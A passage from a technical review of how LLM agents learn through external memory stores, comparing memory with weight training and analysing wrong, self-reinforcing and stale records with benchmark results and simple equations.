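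n/N + (1 − n/N) · ᾱ

If ᾱ is 50% and the firm wants 90% accuracy, the agent needs at least (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) × 4,950 = 3,960 stored examples. With 200 clauses, there are 19,900 pairs, and the agent needs at least 15,920 stored examples. A suitable model trained on examples could learn the rule behind the conventions. How many examples it needs depends on the rule's complexity, which may grow much more slowly than the number of pairs.

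The result depends mainly on the assumption about ᾱ. If the model can infer the rule from a few retrieved examples, or if somebody writes the rule down as a record, ᾱ can reach 90% and the theorem no longer shows a difference between the two approaches. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not compared the approaches on leading models using equal amounts of compute. The experiments they cite have mixed results. In one, agents did better when their reflections were trained into the weights than when they stayed in an external store, and the gap was larger on unfamiliar types of question. In another, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt generalized about equally well.

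Xu and colleagues compare a memory store to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it, whereas a lesson the owner has absorbed is available everywhere. They allow that the model and its store together may improve substantially, and they call external stores the right choice for products, but they deny that the model itself has become more competent. This distinction matters to someone who has to predict how the agent will handle a problem unlike anything in its store, though a developer who wants the build to reach the right server has little reason to care about it.

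### Experiments in which memory helped

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent extract reusable routines from its own attempts at web tasks. After each task, a language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded. If so, the agent wrote down the steps and replaced specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". It kept the routine in its prompt for later tasks on the same website. The agent could also build new routines from earlier ones. For example, after learning to find a place on a map by name, it used those steps in a longer routine for looking up the place's zip code.

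With GPT-4 as the model, the agent with routines completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which use realistic websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The best published agent without human-written guidance for these sites had completed 23.5%. A version of that agent that read pages in the same format as the agent with routines completed 15.0% and took 7.9 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for the agent with routines.

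Many WebArena tasks are variations on a template, so an agent might improve just by repeating a routine with a new product name. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with one task per template. The agent with routines still completed more tasks than the one without, 33.2% compared with 20.5%. This is good evidence that the routines helped with tasks different from the ones they came from, although on the same websites.

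*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general advice. Each record has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines on a strategy, and the agent draws records from failures as well as successes. In the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures raised the agent's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The same addition lowered Agent Workflow Memory's score from 44.4% to 42.2%, which suggests that failed attempts help only if the system turns them into warnings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ReasoningBank raised the share solved from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

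These systems use extra tokens because the agent makes model calls to write its notes and then reads them in every prompt. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, gave that extra budget to an agent without memory by allowing it 15 steps per task, while the agents with memory had 10. The table shows the share of WebArena tasks completed in both sets of tests. The sets cover slightly different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

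| Tests by | Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Hajimiri and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (15 steps) | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (15 steps) | 27.0% | 24.6% |
| | Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (15 steps) | 38.0% | 37.0% |

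The agent without memory did best with all three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash it also used fewer tokens, about 74,000 per task compared with 99,000 for Agent Workflow Memory and 83,000 for ReasoningBank. On a set of office tasks it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation abilities that earlier systems had to supply through notes.

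Their comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the agent without memory also had a filter that removed duplicated text from web pages. The notes may still have taught the agents something, because a memory could improve a ten-step agent yet help it less than five more steps would. But the comparison is useful to anyone deciding whether to add such a memory, and the earlier papers did not make it. It also makes the large gain from 2024 a poor guide to what the same method would add to a newer model.

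HippoRAG 2, built by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, improves the retrieval of facts. A language model extracts short statements from each passage, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello", and the system links the statements and passages in a graph. To answer "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", the system starts from the statements and passages that best match the question and spreads scores along the links. The passage about Montebello then ranks near the top, although the town's name isn't in the question. An ordinary embedding search found the passage about Hort but missed the one about Montebello.

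Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues scored answers to seven sets of questions from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched reference answers. The same model averaged 38.4 without retrieval, 57.0 with the best ordinary embedding search and 59.8 with HippoRAG 2, so most of the gain came from having the text at all. The test covers only one part of continual learning, because it used fixed collections of passages and no agent that acted on what it found.

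### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Unlike WebArena, *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks that they can't complete without remembering earlier ones. In one, an agent buys a television and, in a later session, has to choose a stand that fits it. In another, it plans a group trip as travellers join one by one, with requests such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day. The remaining tasks involve web searches that add one condition at a time, and chains of results from mathematics and physics papers in which later steps use earlier ones.

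MemoryArena compared agents that kept the whole history in the prompt, agents with memory systems such as Mem0, Letta and ReasoningBank, and agents that searched the raw history. Such memory systems score close to the maximum on the conversation benchmark LoCoMo, but they did poorly in MemoryArena. A small GPT-5 model completed no shopping or travel tasks with any of the five memory systems. Averaged across the kinds of task, it completed 12% to 14% with a memory system, 16% when it read its whole history and 20% when it used an embedding search over the raw history.

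In these results, no method completed more than 60% of any kind of task, and the memory systems did worse on average than the full history. This doesn't support Du's account of the benchmark, in which a managed memory raised completion from roughly 45% to over 80%.

Memory clearly helped with one kind of task, although the averages don't show it. In the web searches, where a single session could produce more than 120,000 tokens, the model completed 6% of the tasks with its full history, 24% with Mem0 and 28% with a keyword search. In physics, where it needed exact earlier results, it completed 50% with the full history and 25% with Mem0. He et al. offer two explanations for the weak overall results: memory systems return shortened or reordered fragments instead of a consistent history, and nobody had trained the model to query them or to use what they return.

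The difficulty of the tasks also explains some of the failures. Each travel plan has 30 slots to fill, and no agent completed a single trip, including those that could read everything. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, agents scored between 2.6% and 4.0% across all types of store, even counting partial credit. Scores that low are weak evidence about which store is better. MemoryArena's main results also don't include an agent that started each session with an empty store, so they can't show how much the memory contributed. They do show that how well an agent answers questions about past conversations is a poor predictor of how well it uses past sessions to act.

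### Losing old abilities through new notes

An agent can also become worse at old tasks because of what it stores about new ones. Yu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, with their weights fixed, keep strategy notes and rewrite them as they solved problems. Each model first wrote notes from 30 problems in one area of mathematics, such as number theory or counting and probability, then updated them while working on 30 geometry problems. On held-out problems from the old areas, average accuracy fell from 83.9% before the geometry updates to 81.6% after them.

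This can happen because the agent deletes or rewrites an old note to make room, or because it keeps the note but retrieves a newer one in its place. In another of their experiments, the agent could keep at most 30 skills and deleted the least-used one when the list was full. As it moved from algebra to geometry and then to number theory, it stopped using its algebra skills, so they were the next to be deleted.

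Their remedy is to count how often a note has contributed to a solution that the model judged correct. Notes with repeated support are protected from deletion and rewriting where possible, but the agent can still change the others. This rule recovered most of the lost accuracy on the old areas, which stood at 83.3% after the geometry notes. For the list of skills, they merged similar entries before adding new ones, which raised the final algebra score from 82.6% to 84.4% with GPT-4o mini.

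The evidence for the effect is still thin. A drop of 2.3 points is about five problems in a test of 200, and Yu and colleagues ran the memory experiment with a single random seed. The remedy also has drawbacks, since protected notes take up space that new ones could use, and a wrong note that the model keeps judging helpful becomes hard to remove. Even so, the mechanism is plausible for any store with a size limit, and few studies look for it. One exception is *Learning on the Job* (2026), which measures how often an agent with fixed weights keeps earlier gains and how often it regresses.

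An operator who has kept old versions of the store can undo this kind of loss by restoring individual notes. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of all the model's weights, but has no equally simple way to restore a single skill lost in training.

### Combining memory with training

Few researchers now argue that agents should learn only through a memory store or only through training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October 2026, argues that an agent doesn't strictly need continuous weight updates to balance stability and plasticity. It proposes that the agent use the results of its tasks to improve both its records and its rules for writing, retrieving and deleting them. It also describes weight updates as attractive for stable, well-tested skills that the agent uses often.

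Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining a long-term store with weight training from the start. In their design, new experience goes first into the context and then into the store, where the agent can use it immediately. Occasionally, when the agent is idle, training transfers what is useful from the store into the weights. Because this training is infrequent and can reuse stored examples, they expect less forgetting than with constant training. They reject using only a store because a fixed model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work, and using only training because it takes a lot of compute and is prone to forgetting. Their position paper reports no experiment with the complete design.

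Xu and colleagues also recommend a combination, with separate controls on what may enter the weights. Another argument for weight updates is that language models seem to handle many interrelated details in a prompt poorly, which would limit how many new insights they can use at once. Better notes may reduce this problem. Luo and colleagues describe a form of memory in which a model compresses many similar trajectories into a few general rules, so the agent has far less to read. It is not known how much training such rules could replace, and the answer may change as models get better at using the information in their prompts.

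The choice also depends on what the agent has to learn. The address of a staging server changes, applies to one team and may need to be deleted, so it belongs in a store. A way of diagnosing failed builds that has worked for a year across many projects is better suited to training. The agent could then use the method without searching for it, but nobody could open a record of it, see where it came from or remove it.

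## Wrong records and how their errors spread

A wrong record was already false or misleading when the agent wrote it, with no attacker involved. A stale record was true when written, and a poisoned record is in the store because an attacker wanted it there. Suppose a coding assistant's build fails because of a network fault. The assistant runs a database migration, tries again, and the build passes. It then records, "The build fails unless the migration runs before the tests." The assistant will follow this wrong record in later sessions.

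A failed attempt leads to a wrong record only if the agent stores it as an example to imitate or draws a false lesson from it.

### How an agent comes to write a wrong record

An agent often has little evidence when it writes a lesson. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a trajectory usually comes with a single label, success or failure, so the model has to guess which of the many actions caused the outcome. In one of their examples, from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the memory store held a false rule that a task involving an object and a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The trajectory behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, followed it, and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

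A model can also draw wrong lessons from correct solutions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which a solver works out a rule from a few examples. The model wrote lessons from the solutions and revised them after each puzzle. It had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory, but after ten rounds of revision it solved only 10 of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

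The fall from 100% overstates the damage, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had already solved, and it doesn't solve the same ones every time. In ten repeated runs on 33 such puzzles, average accuracy still fell substantially, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revising notes based on correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could do during an update. It scored 43.2% on new puzzles when it could rewrite its lessons freely, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add lessons and couldn't see the old ones. It scored highest, 76.6%, when it kept the solutions and wrote no lessons. Rewriting lessons therefore lowered the score, and so did letting old lessons influence new ones. The model often merged puzzles that followed different rules, or dropped the conditions under which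 a lesson applied.

### Experience following

A wrong record matters only if the agent acts on it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, use the term "experience following" for an agent's tendency to produce outputs like those in a retrieved record when the present task resembles the recorded one. They studied three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

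- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It retrieves four past questions with their code.
- AgentDriver plans the path of a self-driving car over the next few seconds. It retrieves one past situation with its path.
- CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and names the type of attack, if any. It retrieves three past cases.

For each new task, the researchers measured how closely it resembled the retrieved task and how closely the agent's output resembled the recorded output. They used a plagiarism detector to compare EHRAgent's code. In all three agents, the outputs were more alike when the tasks were more alike.

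This correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied, since similar questions tend to have similar correct answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with the records. Success fell sharply on most tasks when they emptied the stored trajectories or swapped in trajectories from unrelated tasks, but barely changed when they corrupted short lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols. The pattern held across model sizes and in agents that had only lessons to read, although the difference was smaller on questions that mainly test knowledge.

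Agents therefore follow stored trajectories closely but follow stored lessons unreliably. An agent that ignores many of its lessons will also ignore some wrong ones, which limits the damage from errors but also the benefit of having a memory.

### Four rules for what to store

Xiong and colleagues use the term "error propagation" for mistakes that spread when an agent imitates flawed records and stores the results. To measure it, they ran each agent through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks under four storage rules, starting from the same initial records. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

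| What the agent stores | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Every result | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Results that a language model accepts | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Results that match the true answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. CIC-IoT Agent's results differed by only 0.25 percentage points, or three cases out of 1,200.

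Filtering records by a model's judgment nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, although the filter checked only whether the model had declared the task finished. For AgentDriver, a model judged whether the planned path headed for the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions, but the agent still did worse than with its 180 initial records. The two filters left AgentDriver with almost the same number of records, so the 14-point gap between their results came from which records they let in.

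Xiong and colleagues call the strictest rule human evaluation, but no people took part. The experiment compared each output with the known answer or, for AgentDriver, with the path the car should have taken. A deployed agent rarely has this information, because a user who knew the answer would have little reason to ask. Some tasks allow a partial substitute, such as running tests on code, but a clinician's question about patient records has no equivalent check. The last row is best read as what an almost perfect filter could achieve.

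In another run, the researchers isolated the effect of errors in the records by replacing each recorded path with the true one. AgentDriver still retrieved the same past situations. Performance improved at once under every storage rule. The advantage of the corrected records kept growing when the agent stored everything or relied on the model's judgment, as expected if errors spread from record to record. Under the strictest rule, the advantage disappeared after about 2,000 tasks.

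### How far the feedback can go

A calculation with invented numbers shows where this feedback can lead. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it retrieves a correct record and 30% of the time when it retrieves a wrong one. The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The agent retrieves one record per task, and every record is equally likely to come up.
- Each success adds a correct record and each failure adds a wrong one.
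- Nobody deletes or corrects anything.
- The model and the difficulty of the tasks stay the same.

Let a be the success rate with a correct record, b the success rate with a wrong one, and w the share of records that are wrong. The share of new records that are wrong is then

(1 − w)(1 − a) + w(1 − b)

The store's composition stops changing when this equals w. Solving for w gives

w = (1 − a) / (1 − a + b) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

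The agent would fail 10% of the time if all its records were correct. But its failures add wrong records to the store, and these cause more failures, which raises the failure rate to 25%. If each round of tasks replaced the whole store, the share of wrong records would grow from zero to 10%, 16% and 19.6% in the first three rounds and eventually level off at 25%. A store that keeps its old records would reach the same level more slowly.

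The result depends heavily on b, the chance that the agent succeeds despite a wrong record. If b is 60%, the share of wrong records settles at about 14%. If b is zero, every wrong record produces another, and the store eventually fills with them.

Now add a filter that stores wrong results one fifth as readily as correct ones. The failure rate is e = 0.1 + 0.6w, and the share of new records that are wrong becomes

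0.2e / (0.2e + 1 − e)

This equals w when w is about 2.5%, and the agent then succeeds 88.5% of the time. A filter that blocks four fifths of the wrong results cuts wrong records by nine tenths, because each wrong result it blocks would have caused further failures.

A filter lowers the share of wrong records in the store only if it rejects wrong results more often than correct ones. If it discards half of each, the store grows more slowly but still ends up 25% wrong. If it accepts wrong results twice as readily as correct ones, the wrong share rises to 67%. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) analyses the loop with equations of the same form. In its model, the filter's "leniency" is the chance that it accepts a wrong result, and its "sensitivity" is the chance that it accepts a correct one. These affect the store's final share of wrong records only through their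 ratio.

A filter may start out useful and later favour errors. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested one that decides by majority what enters the store. Once most of the store was false, the filter let in the falsehood and kept out the correction.

Real stores violate the assumptions in ways that can make wrong records either more or less harmful. Similarity search returns some records far more often than others, so one wrong record about a common task can do more harm than ten about rare tasks. But an agent may catch a mistake when it retrieves a correct record alongside the wrong one.

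### Deleting records

Since no filter is perfect, Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for removing records later. Let f(t) be the number of times the agent has retrieved a record by time t. A rule based on use deletes the record if the agent has hardly retrieved it since an earlier time s:

f(t) − f(s) ≤ α

For EHRAgent, α was 0 and the period was 200 tasks, so the rule deleted records that had gone unused for that long. A rule based on results looks at how well the agent did whenever it retrieved the record. It deletes the record if

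f(t) > n and (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_f(t)) / f(t) ≤ β

Each Φ is an evaluator's score for one of those tasks, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. EHRAgent used n = 5, and β = 0.7 when the evaluator had the true answers. A record retrieved for ten tasks, six of them successful, would score 0.6 and be removed.

The researchers also combined the two rules. The experiment seems to have deleted records that failed either test, because it left EHRAgent with 248 records, fewer than the 302 left by the rule based on use or the 784 left by the rule based on results. Their formula, however, multiplies the two rules, which would delete only records that fail both tests.

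| Evaluator for storage and deletion | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| | Use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| | Results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| | Combined | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| True answer | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| | Use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| | Results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| | Combined | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

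Deleting unused records shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. But this method doesn't target errors, so a wrong record that the agent retrieves often will survive.

Deleting records based on their past results helped all three agents when the evaluator had the true answers. With a language model as the evaluator, the same rule cut CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, below the 60.3% it achieved without storing anything new. A weak evaluator lets in wrong records and later deletes good ones. Even with a good evaluator, a bad result can be attributed to the wrong record, since an agent may use several at once. EHRAgent, for example, retrieves four at a time. A correct record that is mostly retrieved for hard questions will also have a poor average.

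The rule based on results also removes some records that are poor examples for other tasks. Suppose EHRAgent has correct code for "How many patients came in last year?" and gets the question "How many patients came in for the first time last year?" The wording is nearly identical, but the new question needs different code. Xiong and colleagues call it "misaligned experience replay" when a record closely matches the task but the agent's output is unlike the recorded one. The records their rule deleted resembled the new tasks about as much as the surviving records did, but the agent's outputs were much less similar to the recorded ones. Checking that each record is correct when it enters the store would not catch this problem, because it appears only when the agent uses the record for a different task.

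### Why deleting a rule may not remove the error

The coding assistant with the false rule about the migration follows it for a month, and 20 builds pass. They would have passed anyway, but all 20 trajectories now show a migration followed by a successful build. A developer spots the rule and deletes it. The next time a model looks for patterns in the successful builds, it finds the migration in every one and writes the rule again. The evidence for the rule now looks better than it did at the start, because following the rule produced it.

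In error propagation, the agent reuses a faulty record or copies its output. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for cases where a model instead infers the faulty rule again from trajectories that an earlier version of the rule shaped. Deleting the old rule doesn't change those trajectories or any other rules already drawn from them.

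The paper breaks the process into three probabilities. Let q be the probability that a model writing a new rule reads at least one trajectory shaped by a faulty rule, α the probability that the new rule is then faulty as well, and η the probability that the store accepts it. The probability that all three happen is

q × α × η

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 50%, one attempt in ten adds a faulty rule in this way. A developer can reduce each factor separately, by excluding the affected trajectories, improving how the model draws conclusions, or checking new rules before storing them. The formula covers a single attempt, so it doesn't show that errors multiply over time.

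The evidence that errors in old records are reproduced in new ones in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as faulty if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, new rules were flagged more often if the trajectories they came from had involved a flagged rule. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

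But the flags measure association with failure, so a flagged rule may be correct. If heating food is the hardest chore in ALFWorld, a sound rule about heating will come up mostly in failed tasks and receive a flag. A new rule drawn from those tasks will also concern heating and will probably receive one too. The paper acknowledges this problem but doesn't report how many rules were in each group. It is plausible that errors spread from old rules to new ones, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

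### Keeping trajectories and discarding the guidance

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves trajectories from similar tasks and either reads them as they are, extracts patterns of action from successes, draws up a broader plan from successes, or writes warnings based on failures. It discards any guidance it produced when the task ends.

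The agent uses a log of earlier choices to help it decide among the four options. It looks up to ten similar tasks in the log and averages how well each option worked, giving more weight to closer and more recent tasks. It subtracts 0.05 from the score of an attempt that needed an extra model call, and adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

The experiments used ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and the elementary science simulation ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The table shows the share of separate test tasks completed after the last round, averaged over three runs. "Abstractions" are stored rules and skills.

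| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| | WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| | ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| | WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
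| | ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| | WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| | ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Memory usually helped, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Success averaged about 41% without memory, 49% with abstractions alone or with abstractions and trajectories together, 53.5% with trajectories alone, and 59.9% with Anti-Persistence. Adding abstractions to trajectories lowered the success rate in seven of the nine settings.

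In a few cases, agents did worse with memory than without it. Llama-4-Scout's score in ScienceWorld fell from 9.4% to 7.2% with both kinds of record. ExpeL, an older method that maintains a list of rules, lowered the same model's success rate in ALFWorld much more, from 29.3% to 7.2%. ExpeL also did worse than no memory with Llama-4-Scout in ScienceWorld and with Gemma in WebShop.

Anti-Persistence ranked first of the methods tested in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma in ScienceWorld, storing both kinds of record did better, by 56.3% to 54.1%. With Gemma in ALFWorld, Reflexion did best, with 98.0%. Both margins are small compared with the variation between runs. Anti-Persistence also made only slightly fewer model calls than stored trajectories, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5.

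These comparisons don't show that discarding rules caused the improvement, since Anti-Persistence also tailors its guidance to each task and learns which kind to use. A further test kept those features and changed only whether the agent stored its guidance for later. Discarding the guidance raised success in all four settings tested, by 28 points in ALFWorld and 12.3 in WebShop with Llama-4-Scout, and by 3.3 and 6.7 points respectively with Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is the best evidence for the design, but it doesn't establish that stored guidance does harm by reproducing errors, because the guidance may simply fit the next task poorly.

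Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 screen new skills for Qwen3-Coder-Next in WebShop before they were stored. With this screening, the score for the store of abstractions rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. In a separate test on 30 tasks involving simulated phone apps, the model succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong skills reduced its successes by only about one task, which is consistent with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that agents often disregard such advice. Neither set of results includes the variation between runs.

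An agent that discards its guidance must work out even a reliable procedure again next time, and its store of trajectories keeps growing. Errors can also still carry over, because temporary guidance shapes what the agent does and the resulting trajectory stays in the store. In the migration example, Anti-Persistence would never store the false rule, but the 20 misleading trajectories could still lead a model to infer it.

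### Tracing and repairing an error

Someone has to find a wrong record before it can be repaired. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers distorted records in a model's memory. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Yet when the model looked for the cause without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases. When told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the record appeared to support its answer.

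Some failures of agents with memory have other causes. Lee and colleagues reran an agent without memory on tasks that it usually solved, and it failed 9.7% of the time by chance alone. They also collected 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a record that the agent had followed. The record was wrong in 70 cases and correct but irrelevant to the task in 41. In 45 cases the agent misused a valid record, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. These counts are approximate because the language model had access only to the agent's stated reasoning.

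Correcting the record may not be enough if the error has already entered the conversation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, inserted a false statement into a model's reply at turn 3 of a 15-turn conversation. Three turns later, they repaired the memory, the dialogue or both. Repairing only the dialogue reduced the error's remaining effect on test questions by 27.5%, repairing only the memory by 70.2%, and repairing both by 98.3%. The models were small, with seven billion parameters, but the problem should arise more widely because the user's next question may already assume that the false statement is true.

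The error gradually disappeared when the model rewrote a single running memory after each turn, but it stayed when the model stored each turn as a separate entry. This is compatible with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that rewriting spoils good lessons, because rewriting loses both true and false details.

Recording where lessons came from lets an agent keep them and still check them. Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace system links each lesson to the trajectory that produced it and to a summary of that trajectory. The agent starts with the lessons and opens the source if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. With the links, it failed 4.5% of the tasks that it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% with the lessons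 alone. The links made each task about 17% more expensive.

The links also make it safer to learn from failures, which the filters Xiong and colleagues tested are meant to exclude. On two of the benchmarks, lessons from failed attempts raised scores more than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. Without links, lessons from failures also caused the most new failures. But WikiTrace built its store once and didn't change it during testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether links would stop errors from building up in a store that the agent keeps updating.

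Checking the source also takes room in the context window. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested this with a running ledger, in which a model repeatedly read its own memory, did the next calculation and compressed the result into a new memory. A wrong subtotal planted at the first step spread through the rest of the chain, while chains without a planted error stayed correct. When the model kept the original entries, it could correct the subtotal as long as the entries fitted in its memory budget. In about 70% of the chains, the entries still fitted after four steps. After eight steps, they no longer fitted in any chain, and the model could not correct the error.

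## Records that were true and no longer are

An agent might store "Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later, after the cyclist changes teams, store "Peter Sagan rides for TotalEnergies". The older record is then stale, meaning it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is, so no check at the time of writing could have caught the problem.

A stale result also differs from a retrieval miss. If someone asks which team Sagan rides for now, a record about another cyclist is a miss, while the Bora-Hansgrohe record is an outdated version of the right fact. A better embedding model can reduce misses, but there is no reason to expect it to rank the newer of two records about the same thing higher.

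### Why similarity search can't pick the current version

The user's question mentions Sagan and a team but not the team's name, since that is what the user wants to know, so both records match everything in the question. Suppose the first number in a toy embedding stands for "Sagan's team", the second for Bora-Hansgrohe and the third for TotalEnergies. The question is (2, 0, 0), the old record (2, 1, 0) and the new one (2, 0, 1). Each record's cosine similarity to the question is then 4 / (2 × √5), or about 0.89. In a real store, small differences in wording break the tie, regardless of which record is current.

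To measure how often this goes wrong, Murshed built StaleBench from 892 Wikidata facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams, employers and political parties. A program turned each version into a sentence and added the sentences to a store in chronological order. On the 468 facts he set aside for testing, ranking by cosine similarity put a stale version first for 53.0% of questions and the current one first for 46.4%, and missed the fact altogether for 0.6%. Keyword search with BM25 did worse, putting a stale version first for 59.2%.

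A simple remedy is date-based reranking, which takes the records most similar to the query and moves the most recent one to the top. Reranking the top two records raised the share of correct first results to 92.5%. The share was only 53.3% for the 45 facts with three or more versions, because the current version was often not among those two. Reranking more records would help with those facts, but it would risk promoting a newer record about something else.

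Reranking also leaves the old version in the results. A reader usually receives several records, and for 97.4% of questions the top five contained both a current and a stale version, which Murshed calls contamination. The share was the same before reranking.

### Old and new versions in the same context

Contamination by old versions can make an answer wrong even when the first result is right. Murshed compared two systems that identify the fact from the name in the question and return its newest version first. One keeps all the old versions and the other overwrites them. Their first results were identical for all 468 questions, so any difference in the answers came from the other four records returned. The table also shows what happened when each record included its year.

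| System | Current version first | Old and new in top five | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5-14B, with years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Cosine with date reranking | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Matches names, keeps old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
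| Matches names, overwrites old versions | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

When no years were given, keeping the old versions lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 65.6 points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5 points. Reranking by date doubled how often the first search result was correct, but Qwen2.5-14B gave worse answers with it than with plain cosine search.

The order of the records explains much of this. Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.1% of questions correctly when given only the current statement. Its accuracy fell to 85.0% when a stale statement came before the current one, and to 31.4% when the stale statement came last. The model tended to repeat the last statement, and reranking moves the current version to the front, away from the question. Reversing the order of the same five records raised its accuracy with reranking from 32.9% to 70.3%. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, but its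 accuracy still fell from 98.7% to about 60% when a stale statement was present, so rearranging the prompt would not solve the problem for every model.

In one test, obsolete facts caused errors that unrelated text did not. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads a numbered list of facts and later statements replace earlier ones. They gave models four statements, one of them the current answer, and told them that higher numbers were newer. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. Replacing one of those three with the obsolete version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value.

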